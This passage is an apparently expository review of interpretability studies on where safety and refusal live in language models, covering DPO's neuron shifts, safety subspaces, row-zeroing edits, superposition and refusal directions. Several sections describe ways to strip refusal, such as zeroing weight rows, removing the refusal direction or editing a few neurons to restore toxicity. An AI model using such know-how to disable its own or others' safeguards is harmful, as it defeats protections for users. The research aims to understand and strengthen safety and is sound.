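An anti-toxic neuron has the value vector (−1, 0), which points away from the insult, and an activation of −0.10. The two minus signs cancel, so this neuron also pushes toward the insult, by 0.10. If DPO raises its activation to −0.09, the push shrinks to 0.09.

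Each shift reduces the model's lean toward the insult by 0.01, which would hardly affect the next word. But suppose 100,000 neurons each shift the lean by 0.0003, with 53,000 lowering it and 47,000 raising it. The surplus of 6,000 neurons lowers the lean by 1.8, so a lean of 3 becomes 1.2, and the insult's probability before rescaling drops to about a sixth of what it was.

### Imitating DPO

If this account is right, applying the helpful shifts without the rest of DPO should make a model less toxic. Yang and colleagues patched the four groups into the original models, adding one group at a time. The table gives the toxicity scores, and its last row comes from a separate experiment described below.

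| Change to the original model | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Patch toxic-aligned, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Add anti-toxic, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Add toxic-aligned, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Add anti-toxic, positive (all four) | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
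| Full DPO training | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Change about half the neurons by 1% | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

Patching all four groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and recovered about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma. The patch can outdo DPO because it leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted the wrong way. Patching only those neurons raised toxicity in every model.

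This is good evidence that many small shifts are enough to produce DPO's effect, but weaker evidence that these groups are its mechanism. Every value vector points toward toxicity or away from it, and nearly every activation is positive or negative, so the four groups together contain every neuron whose shift was helpful. A training run unrelated to toxicity would also shift some neurons, probably about half, in a helpful direction by chance. Patching only those neurons might reduce toxicity too. Repeating the experiment with such a run would show how much of the result is specific to DPO.

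The effects of patching neurons also don't simply add up. In Mistral, patching the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons lowered toxicity to 0.455, while patching some 70,000 toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations lowered it only to 0.502. Patching all four groups holds about half of Llama's neurons at the same values for every text, yet its log perplexity stayed at 1.94. This is surprising, because holding that many neurons constant would normally make a model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

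The last row of the table shows an edit that uses no information from DPO. The researchers changed activations by 1% in about 55% of the neurons, lowering those of toxic-aligned neurons and raising those of anti-toxic ones. This matched DPO in Llama and beat it in the other three models. A version that replaced the probe with the average difference between five toxic words and five friendly ones, such as "thanks" and "peace", also worked, though usually less well. The edit has a drawback that perplexity mostly doesn't reflect. Llama's F1 score, which measures how many words its continuations share with the real Wikipedia text, fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

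In another test of the edit, changing half the neurons by 5% reduced toxicity less than changing 55% of them by 1% in all four models. If small shifts just added up, the larger change should have had several times the effect. Later layers must respond to the shifts in ways that the invented example above leaves out, so the example is only a first approximation.

### Many weights, one layer or one direction

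Studies of how preference training changes a model's weights also suggest that its effect is spread out. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after several kinds of such training. DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged in an 8-billion-weight Llama model and 95% in a 70-billion-weight one. When the researchers retrained a model, changing only the weights that had changed before, they got nearly the same model.

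The changed weights were scattered about evenly over almost all layers and matrices, so their small share does not imply localization. A neuron in the smaller model has 12,288 weights of its own, so if 19% of them changed, a typical neuron would have about 2,300 changed weights. Changing a small share of weights can therefore alter practically every neuron. The share may also be an underestimate, because these models store weights with only two or three significant digits, and changes too small to alter the stored number are not counted.

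Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, reached the opposite conclusion by copying whole layers of activations from the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B into its base version. This made the base model favor the answers people had preferred more strongly, and the effect was concentrated in the middle layers. In a regression across the 16 layers, only layer 8 predicted the gain. However, the study used one pair of models and 80 pairs of answers, and the layer-8 coefficient was negative, so a larger difference between the two models at that layer went with a *smaller* gain. A layer's activations also carry forward what earlier layers computed, so copying them at layer 8 can show that the relevant information is present by then, but not that training changed layer 8 in particular. Even if the result holds, it only narrows the effect to a layer, which in this model contains thousands of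 neurons.

The effect could be spread over many neurons and still move the model's hidden vector in roughly one direction. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured how DPO shifted the final hidden vector of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each prompt. The shifts were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities to their average mostly in the high 0.9s. Adding a preference direction to the original model's vector reduced toxicity, up to a point, and subtracting the average shift from the trained model's vector brought its behavior almost back to the original.

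This fits Yang and colleagues' results fairly well, because small contributions from thousands of neurons can add up to a single direction. But Raina and colleagues go further and conclude that DPO teaches models to "behave" without changing what they "believe". They measured the parallel shifts in the last layer, just before the model outputs a word, where a consistent shift toward preferred words is least surprising. They also report that a single direction dominates DPO's changes in the upper layers, such as layers 22 to 30, but this doesn't rule out more complicated changes in earlier layers.

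### Looking for directions that affect only safety

Even if no small set of neurons contains a behavior, the behavior might still have its own directions in the model, each combining many neurons or weights. Some defenses rely on this assumption. They identify the directions in which safety training changed the weights and try to protect them during further training. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

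They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its instruct version. For every matrix, they split the difference into directions, ranked by how much of the change each one accounts for. The top-ranked directions form a candidate "safety subspace". They also tried a second candidate, taken from base models they had trained only on safe answers.

Next they trained copies of each instruct model further, some on math problems and others on harmful answers, and projected the resulting weight changes onto the candidate subspace, which keeps only the part that lies inside it. If training changes two weights by (3, 4) and the candidate direction is (1, 0), the projection keeps (3, 0), which has 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the weight change from harmful training than from math training.

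When Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions, they preserved about a quarter of the training, whether it was on math or on harmful answers. Randomly chosen directions preserved just as much. But changes inside the candidate subspace affected behavior more than the same amount of change in random directions. The table shows results with a quarter of the directions kept. Accuracy is on GSM8K after training on math, and harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's rating, from 1 to 5, after training on harmful answers.

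| Model | Accuracy: start | Random directions | Top directions | All | Harmfulness: start | Random directions | Top directions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
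| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

In the smaller models, the top directions strengthened the effect of both kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behavior in general is sensitive to these directions, and that safety is entangled with everything else the model learns.

The two largest models fit this conclusion less well. In Llama-2-7B, the top directions captured 36% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. For accuracy, the figures were much closer, at 40% and 30%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the top directions were no better than random ones for math but clearly stronger for harmfulness. This suggests that the directions may be partly specific to safety in larger models, but the evidence is weak because the differences in accuracy are within the range of chance.

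Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the reverse. They trained models on math with some harmful answers mixed in, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, but it didn't reduce harmfulness any further. Scores on MMLU and refusals of harmless requests stayed steady in the two models they checked, so general damage or excessive refusal doesn't explain the results.

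They then measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap, on a scale from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for identical ones. The overlap between safety training and harmful training was never the highest of the pairs they compared, though one might expect harmful training to undo safety training and so use the same directions. For the instruct models, math training and harmful training overlapped most. A version of Llama-3.2-1B that they had made safer with DPO gave similar results.

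In their last experiment, the activations for two collections of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for math problems. The results didn't change when they replaced the math problems with harmless requests from a dataset about refusals.

This last test can miss a real difference because it compares only the directions in which activations vary most. For example, two groups of points on a map could lie along parallel east-west lines, each 100 kilometers long and one kilometer apart. Their main directions are identical, so the overlap is 1, yet a straight line between them separates the groups perfectly. Similarly, activations can carry a clear signal that a request is harmful along a direction in which they otherwise vary little. The classifiers described in the previous section did find information about whether a request is harmful, even in randomly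 chosen neurons.

### Explaining the training and controlling the behavior

Defenders of the localized view can reply that Yang and colleagues defined toxic neurons only by their value vectors, either by how closely the vectors align with the probe or by which words they promote, while Wang and colleagues defined them by how well their activations separate toxic examples from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by how much safety training changed them, and the top 20,000 recovered at least two-thirds of the training's effect, although their training method could act only through neurons. Yang and colleagues patched 256 neurons or whole groups of up to tens of thousands, chosen by the direction of their value vectors. They didn't test whether a few thousand well-chosen neurons would recover most of DPO's effect.

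Yang and colleagues also relied on a single probe for each model. In GPT-2, they tried replacing it with three directions, for curses, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed toward toxicity along at least one of these and away from it along another. Chance would produce the same figure, since three coin flips include both heads and tails 75% of the time. For most neurons, the label "toxic-aligned" or "anti-toxic" is therefore a poor guide to what the neuron does. This weakens the case for four meaningful groups, but it doesn't make the localized view more plausible. Yang and colleagues themselves doubt that a neuron has one meaning, because networks can store several concepts in overlapping sets of neurons (superposition).

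Ponkshe and colleagues tested linear subspaces, not neurons, so a few neurons could still be necessary for refusal even if the largest changes from safety training and math training lie in similar directions. A better method might also find a more useful subspace. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, present a defense built around a safety-sensitive subspace. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, the defense cut the average harmfulness score from 14.4% with the best earlier method to 3.6%, and raised accuracy from 26% to 28%. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2026) builds its subspace from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. Training that updated only 0.2% of the weights then produced safety rates of up to 99.6%. These results show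 that a subspace can be useful for protecting or teaching safety, but not that it is specific to safety, which is the claim Ponkshe and colleagues dispute.

The most important reply is that explaining how training changed a behavior is different from finding a way to control it. In the invented example from the first section, tripling neuron B's activation reduced the lean toward the insult from 3 to 1. If training had done this, neuron A would explain none of the improvement, because A didn't change. But silencing A in the original model would reduce the lean to 0.

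Real models may work in the same way. Yang and colleagues showed that DPO hardly depends on turning toxic neurons down, but Lee and colleagues could restore toxicity in a trained GPT-2 by making seven of them easier to activate. Similarly, Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that strongly affect refusal in a particular model, and deny only that this reveals a stable part of the model devoted to safety.

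Research on factual knowledge suggests that where training put a behavior is a separate question from where editing can change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the layers where a tracing method located a fact with the layers where editing the weights successfully changed it. Once the analysis accounted for the choice of layer, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. A poor explanation of training can therefore still point to an effective place to edit, and a successful edit is weak evidence about where training put the behavior.

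How widely a behavior is spread may also depend on training. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) treats refusal in ordinary models as concentrated in a few dominant neurons. Its method disables these neurons while retraining the model to refuse, and randomly drops others so that refusal doesn't come to depend on another small group. If this works as intended, retraining could change refusal from localized to distributed within the same model.

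## The case that many different sets of neurons will do

Finding a small set of neurons that controls a behavior doesn't rule out other sets that would also work. Suppose ten rows of a model's weights each add 1 point toward answering a harmful request, and the rest of the model adds 7 points toward refusing it. The model answers, by 10 points to 7. Setting any four of the ten rows to zero leaves 6 points, so the model refuses. There are 210 ways to choose four rows from ten, and all of them work, including some pairs of sets that have no rows in common. Someone who found one of these sets could reliably change the model's behavior but would be wrong to call it the place that determines whether the model refuses.

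Eswar and colleagues argue that refusal in real models has this kind of redundancy. Zhao and colleagues had found that zeroing rows of weight matrices made models stop refusing. Eswar and colleagues instead zeroed rows to make instruct models refuse more, so the rows they looked for promote *compliance* with harmful requests, as the ten rows in the example do.

### Choosing the rows

For the search, Eswar and colleagues measured how close a model is to refusing, using its scores for the first token of its answer. They took the scores of tokens that open a refusal, such as the start of "Unfortunately", and subtracted the scores of tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". A selector, their term for any method of rating rows, then estimates how much each row contributed to the difference.

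They compared five selectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the difference at the output, one layer at a time, dividing the credit among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If two inputs add 4 and 2 to a sum that has received 3 units of credit, they get 2 units and 1 unit. Integrated gradients (IG) is the averaged-gradient method described earlier. A consensus selector averages the ranks that LRP and IG give each row. The other two are baselines. Mean activation rates a row by the average size of its output, regardless of the output's effect, and the last selector picks rows at random.

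A row that pushes toward "Sure" may do so for every request, harmful or not, and zeroing it would make the model less willing to answer anything. To avoid such rows, the researchers used 64 pairs of harmful requests and similar harmless ones from the CAST dataset, which covers hate, crime, adult content, and medical and legal topics. For LRP and IG, they ranked each layer's rows by how strongly the rows promote compliance, once on the harmful requests and once on the harmless ones, and subtracted the second rank from the first. A row that ranks above 90% of its layer on harmful requests and above 30% on harmless ones has a contrast of 0.6, while a row that ranks above 90% on both has a contrast of zero. A penalty also lowers the scores of rows that matter for predicting ordinary text.

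### More refusals, at a price

Before any edit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 48.8% of the hate requests in the test. It also refused about 30% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful, and solved 51.0% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems. Eswar and colleagues made a separate edit for each type of request. In the last two columns of the table, the first figure is for the hate edit and the second for the crime edit.

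| Selector | Hate requests refused | Crime requests refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 82.4% | 90.8% | 78% / 88% | 29.2% / 18.8% |
| IG | 84.4% | 83.8% | 81% / 66% | 23.6% / 17.1% |
| Consensus | 84.6% | 94.8% | 83% / 87% | 25.5% / 20.1% |
| Random | 38.4% | 29.8% | 46% / 46% | 7.7% / 1.0% |
| Mean activation | 12.4% | 8.0% | 19% / 16% | 13.5% / 30.3% |

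The model refused 82% to 95% of hate and crime requests when the rows were chosen by LRP, IG or the consensus of the two. It refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests, and perplexity rose by only two to four points. These figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers tried 36 settings for each edit and reported the one with the most refusals among those that met their limits on perplexity and refusals of harmless requests. Neighboring settings scored up to 10 or 20 points lower.

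The matched harmless requests were also an easy test. On OR-Bench-Hard, where the harmless requests look dangerous, the share that the model refused rose from 30% before the edits to between 66% and 88% after them.

Most of the drop of 22 to 34 points on GSM8K after the LRP edits probably comes from deleting thousands of rows of any kind, rather than from refusal and arithmetic depending on the same rows. The random edits zeroed at most half as many rows but lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 points. The penalty on rows important for ordinary text seems to have limited the loss from the LRP edits.

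For medical and legal requests, the LRP edits had to zero about 10% of all rows. The edited models solved no arithmetic problems and lost 45 points on MMLU, so their refusals are of little interest. Eswar and colleagues attribute the damage to the number of rows, not the selector. But with IG, zeroing only 1% of the rows was enough for the same two topics, and the model could still solve some arithmetic problems, so the selector matters too.

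The scoring is also open to doubt, because the search looked for rows that affect the opening words of a refusal, and the classifier that counted refusals is sensitive to the same kind of wording. A model that had only learned to open its answers like a refusal could score well. Eswar and colleagues reply that the edits also worked on SorryBench, a separate collection of harmful requests in 45 categories, where the three main selectors reached 76% to 98% for hate and crime. However, the random edits reached 78% and 84% there, so SorryBench hardly distinguishes a well-chosen set of rows from a random one.

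### Random rows in the same layers

Eswar and colleagues compared LRP's edits of Llama-3.1-8B with layer-matched random controls, three for each type of request, to test whether LRP had found the right rows and not just the right layers.

| Type of request | Refused, LRP rows | Refused, random rows in the same layers (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
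| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The best single control reached 38.6% for hate and 36.0% for crime, far below the real edits. This comparison shows that the choice of rows matters, and it is the most convincing part of the study.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the LRP rows were filtered to exclude rows that ordinary text depends on and the random rows were not. Some of the control models may have refused less because they were so damaged that they wrote nonsense, which the classifier wouldn't count as refusal. This is especially likely for medical and legal requests, where the controls lost a tenth of their rows at random. A fairer control would draw random rows that matter equally little for ordinary text. Removing those would probably leave refusals of hate requests near the original 48.8%, so the real edit would still do better, but by about 33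 points instead of 54. The control was also run for only one selector on one model.

### Two lists with little in common

LRP and IG both produced effective edits, but the two methods mostly selected different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows in each method's ranking using the Jaccard overlap, the number of rows in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was between 3% and 6% for every type of request in all four models they edited.

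A Jaccard overlap of 3% to 6% means that two lists of equal length share about 6% to 11% of their rows. The paper describes this as 3 to 6 of every 100 top-ranked rows, which is too low. Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared rows by the number that appear in at least one list, so lists of equal length with an overlap of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their rows. For example, the top 1% of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,376,256 rows is about 13,760 rows. If two lists of this length share 1,310 rows, then 26,210 rows appear in at least one of them. The Jaccard overlap is 1,310/26,210, or 5%, but the shared rows make up about 9.5% of each list. Two random lists of this length would share 1% of their rows.

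The lists therefore differ in roughly nine rows out of ten, yet edits based on either one work. Neither list looks like a poor copy of the other, because neither selector was consistently better. IG produced more refusals in 9 of 10 comparisons on two smaller Llama models, and the two selectors were tied at five comparisons each on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

Changing the selector also altered the list far more than changing the type of request did. In Qwen3-8B, LRP's lists for hate and crime have a Jaccard overlap of 44.5%, which means they share about 62% of their rows, while the LRP and IG lists for hate share about 9%.

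Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many small sets of rows can each produce it. They connect this to evidence that models have several independent directions for refusal. *Tripwire* offers some indirect support. Holding either its own rows or a probe's rows at their harmful values triggered refusals, but the paper doesn't report how much the two sets overlap. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* allows for redundancy by disabling the neurons already found and searching again for backups.

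The case for redundancy still has gaps. The two lists share 1,310 rows, about ten times as many as chance would produce, and these shared rows might cause most of the effect of both edits. Eswar and colleagues could test this by zeroing only the rows unique to one list, then only the rows unique to the other. If each of these edits still made the model refuse, the argument would be much stronger.

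The overlap figures also compare the top 1% of rows, not the rows that were edited. For hate requests in Llama-3.1-8B, the IG edit zeroed 0.5% of all rows and the LRP edit zeroed 2%. The larger LRP set may therefore have contained a bigger share of the IG rows than the overlap figures suggest.

Counting shared rows may also understate agreement, because a neuron in a gated layer has two input rows. If one selector picks one input row from each of 100 neurons and another picks the other row from the same 100, the lists have no rows in common, but the two edits silence the same neurons. More than three-quarters of LRP's top rows in Llama-3.1-8B are MLP input rows, so this could matter. Repeating the comparison with neurons instead of rows would show how much.

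### Sufficient but not necessary

Eswar and colleagues call a selector faithful if zeroing its rows produces the intended effect and zeroing random rows in the same layers doesn't. They explicitly don't claim that the rows are necessary or that the set is unique. Their results support this caution, because if editing either of two mostly different sets makes the model refuse, then most of the rows in either set don't have to be edited to make it refuse.

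But making a model refuse more does not necessarily show how it normally refuses. Weakening whatever promotes compliance can make refusal more likely without involving the parts that usually produce it. There may be many ways to do this simply because many rows help a model answer requests.

Redundancy of this kind is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models largely stopped refusing after losing about 0.5% of their rows and columns. Such a small loss shouldn't have mattered so much if every refusal had working backups, but a model could have many ways of being pushed into refusal and still depend on a few parts for the refusals it already gives. Finding a second set whose removal also stops refusals wouldn't prove that the first was unnecessary, because the model could need both.

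The example of the ten rows also fits a weaker version of the distributed view, in which each row contributes a little and none of the ten is special. The third view adds that researchers can change the behavior without changing all the contributors, and that which contributors they find depends on how they search.

### A ranking can repeat perfectly and still be wrong

Researchers often check a search by repeating it with new training runs or new texts. The result seems more trustworthy if the same neurons turn up. Eswar and colleagues tested this assumption by ranking rows by their importance in predicting ordinary text, once with 8 short passages and once with 128. They measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means an identical order.

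They then zeroed the 30% of rows that each selector rated least important. This should do little damage if the selector is good, because those rows should all be dispensable. The comparison included two common scores for pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting weights. One is the average size of a row's weights. The other, Wanda, multiplies the weights by the typical size of their inputs. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 before the edits.

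| Selector | Agreement between rankings | Perplexity after zeroing the "least important" 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 1 (uses no text) | about 1,050,000 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| Random | not applicable | 762,286 |

Ranking by weight size gives the same result every time because it doesn't depend on the text. Yet deleting the rows ranked least important did more damage than deleting random ones. Ranking by mean activation was almost as repeatable, and the edit based on it also ruined the model. LRP had the least stable ranking in the table, but its edit did less than a hundredth as much damage as the one based on mean activation.

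Repeating a measurement can show that it is consistent, but not that it identifies the rows that matter. Some rows have large outputs on almost any text, so a ranking by average output hardly changes from one sample to the next. But a large output can be useless and a small one essential, depending on what later layers do with it.

Mean activation failed in the refusal experiment too. Zeroing its top-ranked rows was meant to make the model refuse more, but it lowered refusals of hate requests from 48.8% to 12.4%. Eswar and colleagues explain that these rows included some that help produce refusals but almost none that specifically promote compliance with harmful requests. At most 0.01% of the rows scored by mean activation had a strong contrast between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 1.9% to 8.5% for LRP and IG.

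This comparison is less clean than the one on ordinary text. The mean-activation selector never compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so it may have failed because it lacked that contrast rather than because it used activations. A fairer version would rank rows by how much their average activation differs between the two kinds of request. The researchers also measured stability only for the rankings based on ordinary text, so they haven't shown that a highly stable ranking for refusal can be wrong, though the same reasoning applies.

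It also applies to the safety neurons of Chen and colleagues. The overlap of more than 95% between their training runs shows that their score is repeatable, but the evidence that the neurons affect safety comes from their patching experiments.

### Where different studies place the neurons

Different searches for the neurons behind refusal lead to different parts of the network, which we would not expect if refusal had one location. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) ranks MLP neurons by how much their average activation differs between harmful and harmless prompts, and finds the important ones in about the last tenth of the layers. Other studies find them mainly in the early or middle layers, and one finds most of its safety neurons in attention.

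| Study | Candidates | What earns a high score | Where the top candidates are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows and columns of any matrix | A large effect on the model's internal vectors for every harmful request | Mostly attention (77% in Llama-2-7B); first 10 to 16 of 32 layers |
| *Tripwire* | MLP input rows | Reliably higher values on harmful requests | Middle layers: 12–16 of 32 in Llama, 15–21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B |
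| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | A large change in activation after safety training | Top examples in layers 26–30 of 32 in Llama-2-7B |
| Herring and colleagues | MLP neurons | A large difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts | About the last tenth of the layers |
| Eswar and colleagues | Rows of any matrix | Promoting compliance more on harmful than on harmless requests | Mostly MLP input rows (78% in Llama-3.1-8B); layers depend on the selector |

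Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. *Tripwire*, Chen and colleagues, and Herring and colleagues examined only MLP layers, so they couldn't have found anything in attention. The other two studies searched both, and attention accounts for 77% of the safety neurons in Zhao and colleagues' study but only about 15% of LRP's top rows in the audit.

Both figures are less informative than they look. Zhao and colleagues scored MLP units by the length of the vector they add to the layer's output, and attention units by how much they change the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. These quantities have different units, so the balance between attention and MLP layers depends partly on the scales of the two scores. The audit's 78% mostly reflects the number of MLP input rows. They make up two-thirds of all rows in Llama-3.1-8B, so a random selection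 would be about 67% MLP input rows.

Differences in how studies measure activations could explain some of the disagreement about layers. Chen and colleagues and Herring and colleagues both used raw differences in activation, which favor neurons with large activations. If these neurons are more common near the end of the network, this method will favor the late layers regardless of the behavior being studied. *Tripwire* ranked its candidates by AUROC, which depends on the order of the values but not their size, and its results pointed to the middle layers.

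Herring and colleagues' data fit this explanation. They applied the same search to questions about capital cities and to subject–verb agreement. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 87.0% of the top 200 neurons for refusal were in the last three layers, but so were 86.5% of those for capitals and 82.5% of those for grammar. The base model, which seldom refuses, had 82.0% of its top "refusal" neurons in the same three layers. A late position is therefore not specific to refusal. "The last tenth" is also a loose description, since three of this model's 16 layers are almost a fifth of the network.

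Another possibility is that the studies are finding different stages of one process. *From Detection to Refusal* argues that attention detects the harmful words and MLP neurons only transform the resulting signal. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' early attention units and *Tripwire*'s middle MLP rows. The last layers might mainly determine the wording. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that the 20 top-ranked safety neurons in Qwen3-4B are all in the last fifth of the layers, and that silencing the top 50 changed the phrasing of refusals without producing harmful answers. But late neurons must affect more than wording, because Herring and colleagues made models refuse much less often by silencing the late neurons they found.

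Differences in definition and stage can't fully explain why the locations differ, because the audit's two best selectors gave different locations even within one model. The audit used both to find rows in Llama-3.1-8B that promote compliance with the same hate requests. 44% of LRP's top rows were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of IG's were in the first third. In Qwen3-8B, the top rows from both selectors were concentrated in the early layers. A map of safety neurons made with one selector on one model therefore doesn't reliably show where another selector would find them, or where they would be in another model.

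## Whether the single neuron is the right unit

If changing either of two mostly different sets of neurons can make a model refuse more, refusal may have many separate causes. It may instead have one cause, such as a direction in the residual stream, to which thousands of neurons each contribute a little. Each search would then find a different sample of those neurons, and single neurons would be the wrong unit for describing refusal, even though changing enough of them makes the model refuse more.

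### Superposition

The best-known reason to doubt that the single neuron is the right unit comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern of activations across several neurons, so that one neuron serves several concepts. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines the superposition hypothesis as the claim that a model represents more features, approximately linearly, than its activation space has dimensions.

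Suppose two neurons store three concepts as activation patterns: insults as (1, 0), medicine as (−0.5, 0.87), and football as (−0.5, −0.87). These patterns point as far apart as three directions in a plane can. A later layer reads each concept by taking the dot product of the activations and the concept's pattern, ignoring negative results. The table gives the three readings in the order insults, medicine, football.

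| Text | No edit | Neuron 1 silenced | Neuron 2 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Medical | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| About football | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, −0.75, 0.75 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |

Neuron 1 perfectly separates insulting text from other text, so a search would label it an insult neuron. Silencing it removes insults but also weakens the signals for medicine and football by a quarter. Silencing neuron 2 does not affect insults, but it makes medical text indistinguishable from text about football. No neuron here represents medicine alone.

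Removing a direction has side effects too. Removing the component along the medicine pattern brings the medicine reading to 0, as intended, but also lowers the insult reading on insulting text from 1 to 0.75, because the two patterns aren't at right angles.

Superposition can distort readings even without an edit. A text that is both insulting and medical gives activations of (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for both concepts drop to 0.5. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together.

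### Directions for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that each of 13 open chat models had one direction in its residual stream that controlled refusal. Removing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Refusal can depend on a direction and still be localized in neurons, because something has to write that direction into the residual stream. Suppose refusal requires a total contribution of 6 along the direction. Six neurons could each add 1, or 6,000 neurons could each add 0.001, and the direction would look the same. Silencing the six neurons would work about as well as removing the direction in the first case, but in the second the direction would be the only practical unit. Attention heads also write to the residual stream, so the contribution might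 not come mainly from neurons.

A single direction may also be too simple a unit. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several directions that affect refusal independently. They also found cones of directions, in which mixtures of a few basic directions also affect refusal. They point out that directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, since removing one in an early layer can change how strongly another appears in later layers.

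### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network designed to undo superposition. It turns a model's internal vector into a much longer list of features, most of them zero on any given token, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each feature adds a fixed direction to the rebuilt vector, much as a neuron adds its value vector. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would learn three features, one per concept. Switching off the medicine feature would not affect insulting text, because the feature is already zero there, whereas the edits to medicine's direction and to neuron 2 both affected other concepts.

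Real autoencoders fall short of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the main complaints: the rebuilt vector is only an approximation, which leaves an error nobody can interpret, and one concept can split across several features.

Redundancy also occurs among features. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study refusal and found backup features that stay dormant until other refusal features are suppressed. If refusal has backups even among features, Eswar and colleagues' results can't be attributed simply to the choice of rows as the unit.

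*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* gives a mathematical argument for using autoencoder features. It treats the internal vector as a sum of many concept directions, r of which matter for safety, and compares how well two methods recover the r-dimensional subspace those r directions span. The direct method subtracts the average vector for harmful answers from the average for safe refusals and returns the line through the result. The other method finds the autoencoder features whose averages differ between refusals and harmful answers, and returns the subspace their directions span.

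An error of zero means perfect recovery. The direct method's error is exactly √(r − 1), however much data it has. With five safety concepts, that is 2. For the autoencoder,

error ≤ 2√r·ν / (σ₀ − √r·ν)

where ν is the error in the features' directions and σ₀ is small if some of the safety directions nearly coincide. With r = 5, σ₀ = 1 and ν = 0.05 (invented values), the error is at most about 0.25, and a better autoencoder would lower it further.

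The proof needs two strong assumptions. The first is that safe refusals and harmful answers differ on average in every safety concept and in nothing else, though in practice refusals are usually shorter and differ in tone. The second is that each concept activates its own feature, with little leakage between features and with nearly the right direction. This second assumption includes most of what a skeptic about autoencoders would dispute.

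Even with these assumptions, the result is not evidence against neurons. Both methods start from the model's internal vectors, and the direct one fails only because a single direction can't span five dimensions. Computing a separate difference for each kind of harmful request might recover several dimensions without an autoencoder. The argument also depends on Wollschläger and colleagues being right that refusal has more than one direction, because if it has only one, r is 1 and the direct method's error is zero.

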